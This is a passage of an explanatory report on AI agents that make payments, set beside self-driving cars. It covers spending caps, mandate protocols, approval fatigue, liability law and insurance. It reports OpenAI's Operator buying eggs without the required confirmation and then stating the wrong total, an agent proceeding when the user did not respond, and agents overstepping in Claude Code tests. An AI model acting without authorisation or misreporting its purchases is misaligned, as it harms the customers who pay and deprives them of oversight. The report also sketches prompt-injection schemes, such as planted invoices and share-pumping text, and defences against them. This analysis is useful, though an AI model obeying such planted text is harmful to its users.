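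The balance of the prepaid account sets the worst possible loss, and the cap on each payment only affects how quickly it can happen. With the cap, emptying the account takes three payments instead of one, so a customer who reacts to the first alert can save $200. Raising the cap to $150 would let the agent pay the electricity bill, and the worst loss would still be $300. A cap that is too low may even make the record harder to check, because an agent trying to pay $118 could split it into payments of $100 and $18.

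The $300 limit also applies only until the next refill. If the customer refills the account every month without checking it, a fraudster could take $3,600 in a year.

The prepaid account rules out some of the most valuable tasks, including moving idle savings, which could earn $320 to $490 a year on $10,000. A bank could allow this more safely by letting the agent transfer any amount, but only between accounts in the customer's own name, so it couldn't send the money to a stranger. The remaining risks would be smaller, such as a poor interest rate or a bounced rent payment. Chris Ward of Truist told the panel covered by American Banker that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money.

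### Recording what the customer authorised

Card networks are building limits of this kind into their payment systems. In Visa's system, the agent gets a token, a substitute card number that only that agent can use. The customer confirms each instruction with a passkey, usually by fingerprint or face on their own phone. The agent then requests payment details for one amount at one merchant. Visa checks that this request matches the customer's instruction and that the merchant's charge matches the request. The agent's maker must also register with Visa. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, Visa's public rulebook has expressly covered agents since April 2026, while Mastercard's public rules did not mention them and the company relied on separate programmes.

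Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further in letting a customer approve limits in advance and leave. Its first version had intent and cart mandates, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates what the agent may buy from what it may pay. Suppose a customer wants a kettle for up to $60 from either of two shops by Friday:

1. The agent drafts these limits, and the customer approves them on a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved. This produces a pair of signed "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
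2. The agent chooses a kettle, and the shop sends a signed record of the item and its price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket. Each contains a code computed from the shop's record, so nobody can use the payment for a different basket.
4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the customer's limits, then releases a payment credential. The shop checks the basket.
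5. The shop and the payment processor send back signed receipts.

The checks must run in fixed code, even if the shop uses an AI agent. A planted message might persuade the customer's agent to attempt a $600 payment, but the code would still compare that amount with the $60 allowed and block it.

Mastercard developed a compatible system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Fourez (2026) presents it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a tamper-resistant record that all parties can use in a dispute. Under the draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. One example in the specification is an instruction to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. The system would block an order that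 came to $320 or went to a different shop, but might allow one for a child's racket.

A law firm's article on Mondaq describes a subtler case, in which an agent books a flight that meets every condition the customer set but leaves only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer had not asked for enough time to make the connection, because no one would think to. American Express, which published its own method of recording customers' instructions in October 2026, warns that its planned protection may not cover requests such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

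A signed record also can't show that the seller is honest. Payment executives quoted in Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reported agents buying from fake online shops that never deliver. Some agents pay with a one-time virtual card limited to the exact price. This stops the shop from charging more or reusing the card number, but the customer still loses the original payment. Restricting agents to a list of approved shops would help more.

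Permissions that last for weeks carry extra risk. Under Mastercard's draft, a customer's advance permission can last from 24 hours to 30 days. Google's protocol recommends the shortest period necessary, and forbids an agent from presenting a permission again unless the previous attempt was rejected. That rule is meant to prevent duplicate purchases, but it works only if the agent obeys it. Card networks would be wise to refuse the second payment themselves.

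Most of these protections are too new to have a track record. American Express had no live integrations in October, and Visa still describes its product as in development. They also depend on how the agent pays. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a system for paying in stablecoins (digital tokens usually tied to the dollar), which settles instantly and gives customers no standard way to reverse a payment.

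### How Robinhood separates the money

Robinhood gives trading agents a separate account. Its *Trading with your agent* includes an early list of the agent's tools, which can look up accounts and prices and simulate, place and cancel orders. None of them can withdraw money, so a stranger who hijacked the agent couldn't simply send themselves the balance, but they could still use it to place orders.

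But the agent can read much more than it can trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent sees the balances, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Someone who put $500 in the agent's account and kept $200,000 in other Robinhood accounts would be risking $500 in trades but revealing balances totaling $200,500. A fraudster could use that information to choose a victim and write a convincing message. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that once the data reaches an outside AI provider, that provider's terms apply.

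Giving an agent a separate account doesn't protect the money inside it. The agent could lose all of it through bad trades. A fraudster who owned shares in an obscure company could also plant text urging agents to buy them, then sell at the higher price. By default, Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade, but they can tell an agent to stop asking, which leaves the account balance as the main limit on losses.

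### The $31 eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He signed in to his grocery accounts so it could search them, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, switched to the delivery service Instacart, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had stepped away and learned of the purchase from his card's app, according to his column, reprinted in the NZ Herald.

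OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before any purchase, and the company admitted that Operator had failed to ask. Operator also gave Fowler the wrong total, $19.68. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records the case as an unauthorised transaction. The alert came only after the purchase. Fowler had requested information, and the only safeguard against a payment was a rule that Operator itself had to follow.

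OpenAI first responded by improving the training. When it tested Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. It asked for 91% of all actions that needed confirmation, about the same as Operator, though OpenAI says flaws in the test made this figure too low. OpenAI also kept Operator's "watch mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as banks if the user leaves the conversation. The tests didn't measure whether users read the confirmation requests before answering them.

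The bigger change came in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which Dots uses to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and says the agent never receives the card details. Users can approve a purchase with a fingerprint or Face ID. An agent that doesn't request approval should therefore be unable to pay, which is a much firmer safeguard than training it to make the request.

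However, the wallet can only protect payments that go through it. Operator used a card that Fowler had saved with Instacart, and an agent signed in to a shop today could in principle do the same. OpenAI also plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. That would make Dots more useful, but users would then rely on the limits for the protection that a person's approval provides now.

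### Approving without checking

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure isn't proof that users were careless. But a separate Anthropic study found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but less so for bank transfers, which are harder to reverse.

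Experiments with planted errors give better evidence of whether people check. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A customer approving a grocery order on a phone is unlikely to try as hard as these specialists, who knew that researchers were studying their work.

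A 2025 study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested something closer to household use. In it, 248 people worked with an AI agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and some groups were more involved than others at each stage. Involving people helped in some cases, but they easily trusted plans that only looked plausible.

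Checking gets harder as mistakes get rarer. In an older experiment, from 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff screen bags. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30%. If people checked payments the same way, improving an agent would have these effects per 1,000 payments:

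- With errors in half the payments, the customer would miss 500 × 0.07 = 35 errors.
- With errors in 1% of payments, the customer would miss 10 × 0.30 = 3 errors.

The agent's errors would fall fifty-fold, but the errors the customer missed would fall only about twelve-fold. The better agent would still be safer overall, but the customer would catch a smaller share of its errors.

An agent's maker could make approval work better by occasionally showing customers a harmless test payment with an obvious error, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into scans to keep screeners alert. Approval requests could also highlight what has changed, such as a new account number or a bill twice as high as last month's. Many firms already save their strictest checks for the payments that matter most. In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 61% reserved real-time identity checks for large or risky payments.

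Software can also do the checking. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Using a model avoids the problem of human reviewers getting bored, but one that misses about one in six such cases shouldn't be the only protection for a $20,000 account.

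Approval also fails if the agent doesn't wait for an answer. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that the agent could sometimes go ahead when the user didn't respond to its request for feedback, although it required input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart. An agent should never make a payment when the user hasn't responded to its request for approval.

### Drivers who stop watching

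A driver supervising a car gets no request to approve and must notice a mistake unprompted, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with the system on, and it warned them to pay attention 3,858 times, about once every three miles. Around half of the warnings came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the car to detect. Over the month the drivers learned to satisfy the system without watching the road. They responded before the warnings escalated, but around the time of the warnings they were increasingly likely to look away, take both hands off the wheel or do something else.

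The sample is small, and the study could not show how many crashes the inattention would cause. Crash investigations suggest the problem is real. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an inquiry that reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was thought to be in use. NHTSA could classify 467 of them, and in 211 the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. These figures leave out every crash that an attentive driver prevented, so they don't show how often supervision fails.

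Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA later opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Tesla has since relied more on a camera that watches the driver's face, which is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel. But a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it, and the camera can't detect that.

Better software may make supervision worse, as it did for the people searching images. A driver whose car makes a mistake every ten miles has good reason to keep watching. If the car makes one every 10,000 miles, a typical driver would see only about one a year, but would still need to be ready for it on every trip.

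### What replaces spending limits in a car

Several of the safeguards for payments have no equivalent for vehicles. A car's driving decisions can't wait a day for someone to review them, and nobody can reverse an injury. Most importantly, an account's balance limits how much money can be lost, but there is no similar limit on the harm a car can do, and a single mistake can kill someone.

A low speed limit is the closest thing a vehicle has to a spending cap, because it reduces the harm a crash can do. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 50 miles an hour has four times the energy it has at 25. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011, from American crashes in the 1990s, that a pedestrian's average risk of death was 10% when hit at 23 miles an hour, 50% at 42 and 90% at 58. Driverless delivery carts and shuttles often travel slowly for this reason,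 but a taxi limited to 23 miles an hour would be little use on most main roads.

Companies therefore also limit where and when a car may drive itself. Engineers call the permitted conditions its operational design domain. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which California approved in 2023, could take over only on certain freeways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles an hour. A driverless taxi service normally keeps to an area that the company has mapped and tested, much as a list of approved payees restricts where money can go. These limits keep the car away from situations it has never handled, but it can still crash on an ordinary street within them. The limits can also fail, as when a routing error sent a Waymo onto the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

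After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 involving Tesla's driver assistance, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors and Ford confined their hands-free systems to mapped highways, but Tesla left the choice of road largely to the driver, so the safety of its system depends more on the driver's attention.

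Weather limits work when a forecast gives enough warning. For example, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, and imposed a stricter limit by suspending service in six cities. These limits leave passengers without a ride when walking or waiting for a bus is most unpleasant, so a city can't rely entirely on a service that closes in storms.

When something goes wrong during a trip, a self-driving car must keep steering and braking until it reaches a safe place, even if part of the system has failed. Switching off its software at 60 miles an hour would leave nobody driving, whereas revoking an agent's access to a bank account leaves the customer's money where it was. Companies such as Waymo therefore fit backup computers, brakes and steering. Pulling over can also cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her about 20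 feet as it tried to pull over, which its software was designed to do after a collision.

Remote help is the closest equivalent to asking the customer for approval, but it suits only a car that has stopped or is moving slowly. If a remote worker took five seconds to understand a scene and answer, a car at 60 miles an hour would travel 440 feet in that time. The answer may also be wrong, as it was when a worker in Michigan failed to recognise a school bus that was loading children. A stopped car can wait for a second opinion unless it is blocking an emergency vehicle, such as a fire engine.

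## Who pays when an AI system errs

Suppose a customer tells an agent to order a birthday present for up to $200, and the agent pays a shop $2,000. A payment cap at the bank would have blocked the payment, but the customer never set one, so someone has to bear a loss of up to $1,800.

In the United States, who bears the loss when an AI agent's payment goes wrong depends on how the agent paid and what caused the problem. If the agent simply made a mistake, the customer will usually have to pay, though they may be able to avoid the loss if the agent used a credit card. If a thief stole the login, the bank usually has to refund the money. The law is least clear when a stranger tricked the agent into paying.

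### The $2,000 payment under American law

Most disputes of this kind depend on whether the payment was an authorised transaction, meaning the law treats it as the customer's own and the bank does not have to refund it.

Regulation E, a federal rule, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's account. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss pays at most $50 of what the thief took. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and there is no limit on losses after a customer has ignored a statement for more than 60 days. In a dispute, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains.

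The agent's $2,000 probably falls outside this protection. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* classes a transfer as unauthorised if someone else starts it without "actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person the customer gave the card or login to. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their instructions. The customer is "fully liable" for what that person does until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting their transfers.

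A customer could object that an AI agent isn't a co-worker. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank could reply that the customer gave the login to the company that runs the agent, which is an organisation, or that the agent is only a tool, in which case the customer made the payment. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning when it let Perplexity's shopping assistant back onto Amazon, so an argument that helps customers use agents could also make it harder for them to get refunds.

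Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on how things looked from outside, and a shop that receives a valid card number can't see a $200 limit in the customer's chat with the agent. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, concludes that this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

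Regulation Z also lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. A customer who refuses the $2,000 parcel therefore has a better chance of recovering the money if the agent used a credit card rather than a debit card. The shop usually bears the loss. The card issuer refunds the customer and then reclaims the money through the shop's bank, unless the shop can show that the customer authorised the purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes that shops have no accepted way to prove this when an agent placed the order.

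Shops have reason to worry that customers who regret their agent's purchase will report it as a failed delivery. Large shops can negotiate contracts that make the agent's maker cover such losses, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. Target has changed its terms to treat agents' purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

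Wire transfers give customers the least protection. They are governed by state law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is nearly identical in every state. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. The customer can avoid this by proving that the thief did not get in through someone the customer trusted or a source the customer controlled. A customer who had given an AI agent the password would find that hard to prove.

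### Error, manipulation and theft

Now suppose the agent read a fake invoice containing planted instructions and sent the $2,000 to a fraudster. The customer can argue that the fraudster, not the agent, started the transfer and had no authority to do so. Regulation E's commentary supports customers when a criminal obtains their card or login by fraud. The bank can reply that this fraudster never had the login, that the customer gave it to the agent, and that the customer would have been liable if a human helper had fallen for the same invoice. The bank's argument fits the regulation's wording better, but even the Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the open questions.

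The result might change if the planted text made the agent reveal the password and the fraudster then logged in. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised when a third party makes it with a login stolen in a data breach or obtained through "fraudulent inducement". The customer would have lost the same $2,000, but would have a much stronger claim because the fraudster sent the money instead of the agent.

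The customer's position is strongest if hackers steal the login from the agent's maker. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues FAQs Electronic Fund Transfers* points out that negligence does not increase a customer's liability under Regulation E, so banks can't reduce the refund by arguing that the customer was careless to share a password with an agent.

| What went wrong | Bank transfer or debit card | Credit card | Wire transfer |
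| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misread its instructions | Customer probably pays | Customer probably pays, unless they can refuse the goods | Customer probably pays |
| A stranger manipulated the agent | Unsettled, but the wording favours the bank | Unsettled | Customer probably pays |
| A thief stole and used the login | Bank refunds all or most of it, if the customer reports in time | Card issuer refunds all but $50 at most | Customer may pay if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

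A customer who no longer trusts an agent should tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent. Once the bank has been notified, any later transfers by that agent count as unauthorised under Regulation E. This would protect the customer if the agent sent another $2,000, but it would not recover the first. The National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and maker when a customer calls, and to be ready to replace the customer's credentials on request.

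### What the banks' new terms can change

Wells Fargo's terms treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer, and JPMorgan's will do the same from January. But customers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Updates Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) reports the CFPB's position that a bank cannot use an agreement to change the customer's liability.

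The new clauses therefore matter less than they appear to. When an agent misreads its instructions, the clauses mostly repeat what the regulation already provides. When a thief uses a stolen login, they can't make the payment authorised. TechRadar described customers as fully at fault even if their agent "gets hacked", which overstates their liability for that kind of theft. The clauses could have some influence when a stranger manipulates an agent, because a bank would cite them as evidence of what the customer had agreed the agent could do. A court could still find that the law requires a refund.

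Banks have much more freedom to decide what they allow. They can prohibit customers from sharing logins, block agents, or offer a secure connection with its own limits. They can also reduce any protection they offer beyond the legal minimum. A customer who breaks the bank's terms might lose access to online banking while keeping every right under Regulation E.

Under Regulation E, customers owe nothing for mistaken transfers that their bank or its employees start, and this would probably extend to a bank's AI agent that moves money on the bank's initiative. Citi says customers who use its AI tools take on no extra liability. These protections are a good reason to prefer a bank's agent to an outside one, and they give banks a commercial advantage over companies like Meta.

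### Where lawyers and officials disagree

Goodwin considers the division of losses between banks and customers "largely settled" in the banks' favour, but Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare*, by another law firm, Baird Holm, describes "a mass of unanswered questions" about payments that exceed the user's limits.

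Goodwin is probably right about ordinary errors, because the commentary is explicit about helpers who exceed their authority. Lande's warning is more persuasive for fraud. The bank has to prove authorisation, and if an agent used the customer's login, the bank's records may not show whether the agent, the customer or a thief made the payment. The bank could then refund some payments that agents actually made. Courts have had little chance to settle any of this, though Hill (2026) reported in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect litigation.

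An article on Mondaq suggests calling payments like the $2,000 one "misauthorized". The customer delegated something, the agent was genuine and the shop acted in good faith, but the result went beyond what the customer meant. Each party has a plausible account but only part of the record. The loss may fall on whichever of them can't produce evidence, so signed records of the customer's instructions are very important.

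Federal officials have said little about who should pay. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association found that no federal regulator had issued specific guidance on payments by AI agents. At the Senate hearing in November, Rebekah Jurata, the Treasury nominee, declined to say who should be responsible for an agent's unauthorised transfer, citing "a lot of unanswered questions". According to FedScoop, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed exempting AI companies from liability in September, telling a House committee that they should be "liable for what they build and generate". He was speaking about AI in general, and his statement does not change the payment rules. The Paypers reported that officials privately think the law may need clarifying.

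### Claims against the agent's maker

A customer who can't get a refund from the bank could sue the company that made the agent for breach of contract, arguing that the agent exceeded a clear instruction. The company will point to its terms of service, which may disclaim responsibility or cap what it owes. Hua and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under a similar cap, a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $1,800.

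Product liability law is a poor fit too. American courts generally reserve it for injuries and damage to property, and leave purely financial losses to contract law. A customer might do better by accusing the company of deception, for example if it advertised a spending limit that the agent could ignore.

Even a good claim may not be worth bringing, because a lawyer could easily cost more than $1,800. Many online services also require each customer to go to private arbitration alone, so customers can't split legal costs through a class action. For these reasons, participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many customers would pursue small claims. The customer may also need the agent's logs, which the company holds.

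Hua and colleagues propose a way around these obstacles. The maker would deposit money with an automatic escrow and promise, for instance, that its agent will never make a payment above a set amount. The software would record each action and send the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so that the maker couldn't secretly edit it later. If the user complained, an independent verifier would compare the record with the promise, and the escrow would pay a fixed sum for a violation. A maker that failed to produce a matching record within three days would lose automatically.

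In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when agents recorded permissions in a more structured form. It wrongly flagged about 7% of runs without violations. Such a scheme works well for a $200 limit, which software can check, but not for a promise to buy a "suitable" present.

### American Express's promise

In April 2026 American Express announced what it described as the industry's first protection for mistakes by AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the protection to customers who use an eligible American credit card and an agent registered with the company. The agent must have sent American Express a record of the purchase the customer approved, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other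 reasonable costs caused by the mistake.

The $2,000 present would clearly qualify if the record included the $200 limit. A disappointing present that cost $190 would not. Because the protection covers cases where a genuine agent exceeds its instructions, it would fill much of the gap that Regulation Z leaves.

American Express says on its website that it will provide protection against incorrect purchases by AI "in the future", and that it will publish the full terms and a list of registered agents later. Customers should not count on the protection until both are available, although Kiplinger has advised readers that American Express is the only card provider offering it.

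### Who is liable when a car crashes

When a car uses driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is still the driver and is normally liable for a crash. The injured person can also sue the carmaker, arguing that the system was defective or that the company misled drivers about what the system could do. The most important test of such claims so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

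In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and the driver 67% responsible. The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the award against the company to about $243 million. The driver had already settled with the families.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in November 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports Tesla's argument that the car had no defect and that the driver, McGee, caused the crash through recklessness. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' side responds that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled him about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th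 Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网科技, 2026). If the court based that limit on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

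If the verdict stands, carmakers could owe large sums even when a driver was mostly to blame. The verdict would not make them liable for every crash with driver assistance on, because the victims still had to persuade a jury that Tesla itself had done something wrong.

A driverless vehicle has no driver to share the blame, so the injured person's claim is mainly against the company that runs or built the car. State laws differ on traffic offences. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. In California, police could not ticket a driverless car in the ordinary way. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to cite. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation.

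### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has settled more of the rules on responsibility in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a government authority approves particular vehicles as self-driving, and a company must be responsible for how each one drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence. The company must deal with the problem, and the authority can fine the company or suspend the vehicle's approval.

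The person in the seat, the "user-in-charge", keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and ensuring that children wear seat belts. They must also take over if the car alerts them with enough notice, and they become responsible for the driving again once the notice period ends. Vehicles that need no user-in-charge have a licensed operator, with duties such as responding to breakdowns.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a car that causes a crash while driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the carmaker. The insurer may refuse or limit a claim by an owner who tampered with the software or neglected a safety-critical update. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the victims waited more than six years for a verdict, and Tesla was still contesting it more than a year later.

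The British rules would not have protected McGee, because they apply only to vehicles approved to drive themselves, and Autopilot is driver assistance. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Most of the Act is not yet in force, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

### The EU's new product liability rules

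The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a car or runs on a company's servers. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, a court can also order the maker to disclose what it knows, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Makers remain liable for defects that their later updates introduce, and they can't exclude liability in their terms of service. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim against an importer or the maker's representative in the EU.

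For payments, the directive's most important limit is that it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car could claim, and so could someone whose agent deleted years of family photographs. The customer whose agent spent $2,000 instead of $200 would have to rely on contract and payment law.

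Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any business. Products on sale before the deadline stay under the old rules, but a substantially updated product can count as new. Companies often change their agents, so many existing ones could soon come under the new rules. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue over AI under ordinary negligence law, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

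### What insurance covers

Few people have insurance that would pay for an AI agent's mistake. Federal deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails but does not cover mistaken payments. A standard American home insurance policy covers up to $500 for unauthorised use of a bank card, but excludes use by someone the policyholder entrusted with the card. An insurer could well argue that this exclusion applies to an agent.

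Parts of the insurance industry are moving to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, while some insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for claims that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. By contrast, in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a company's AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy would not pay for a mistake if the tool was making errors no more often than the assessment had predicted.

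Insurers worry more about thousands of simultaneous claims than about one large claim. Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not with a single AI failure that hit thousands of companies. A planted message that misdirected millions of copies of one agent could cause such a failure.

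Car insurance is further ahead because most states require drivers to have it, and it covers a driver's ordinary mistakes whether or not driver assistance was on. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners in Arizona roughly half its usual rate for miles driven with Full Self-Driving on. The driver remains liable and Lemonade covers the claims, so it stands to lose money if the supervised system does not reduce them. Companies that run driverless cars in California must show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages.

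### Who should bear the loss

Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it with the least expense and effort. Sometimes that is the customer, such as someone who gave an agent a login to their main account when they could have set a $200 cap in ten seconds. Making other people pay for such choices would encourage carelessness and raise the price of agents for everyone.

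But customers can't repair the agent. Suppose a million people use it, and each year one in 1,000 of them loses $1,800 to the same kind of error. The total loss is $1.8 million, or $1.80 per customer. If the maker could halve that loss by spending $500,000 on better testing, customers would save $900,000. A maker that had to pay for the errors would do this, but one whose customers bear the losses has less reason to.

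Carmakers' supporters argue the opposite in *Benavides*. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' group objected that carmakers should not be punished for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Each group has a financial interest in its position. The objection about recklessness is weaker if a company's own marketing encouraged the driver to stop watching the road.

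Banks can prevent some losses that neither customers nor makers can. They can enforce a cap or delay a payment to a new payee, and the receiving bank can notice an account that collects money from hundreds of strangers. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025), which is about payment fraud in general, urges regulators to focus more on the banks that receive fraudulent payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The rule is for people who were deceived, so it would not cover an AI agent's ordinary mistake, and it is uncertain whether it would apply if the agent was deceived.

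Strong consumer protection could also lead more people to use agents. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to debit cards. But a bank that had to pay for every error by software it did not choose, and often can't recognise, would have good reason to block all agents. Bank of America is limiting them until it works out who is liable.

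It would make more sense to divide the losses according to what each party controls. The customer would bear the loss from a bad purchase they approved within the limits, the agent's maker would pay when the agent broke a clear instruction, and the bank would pay when it let through a payment above a cap it had agreed to enforce. For the $2,000 present, the customer would bear at most $200 and the maker the other $1,800. If an agent made the same mistake in a million accounts, its maker would owe $1.8 billion, which could bankrupt a small company. This arrangement would therefore work only if makers had to hold enough insurance or capital to pay.

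## How reliable is reliable enough

How many mistakes an AI system can be allowed to make depends mostly on how bad the worst one could be. With the illustrative figures used below, a household could accept an error in one out of every 40 small payments and still break even, but a one-in-100,000 chance of losing its savings might be too high.

### As good as the average person

The usual starting point is to compare the AI system with the average person doing the same job. If a driverless car replaces an average driver and crashes slightly less often, fewer people get hurt. If a household pays three bills late each year and an agent would pay only two late, the household gains from using the agent.

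A careful driver who switches to an automated car that is only as safe as the average driver becomes less safe. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warned the government in 2025 that comparing automated vehicles with drivers as a whole can hide important differences, because human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

Applying the standard also requires knowing how often people make mistakes. Police records provide a figure for driving, but there is no similar record of how often people pay the wrong company or forget a bill, so nobody can yet test whether an AI system handles payments as well as the average person.

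### As good as a careful person

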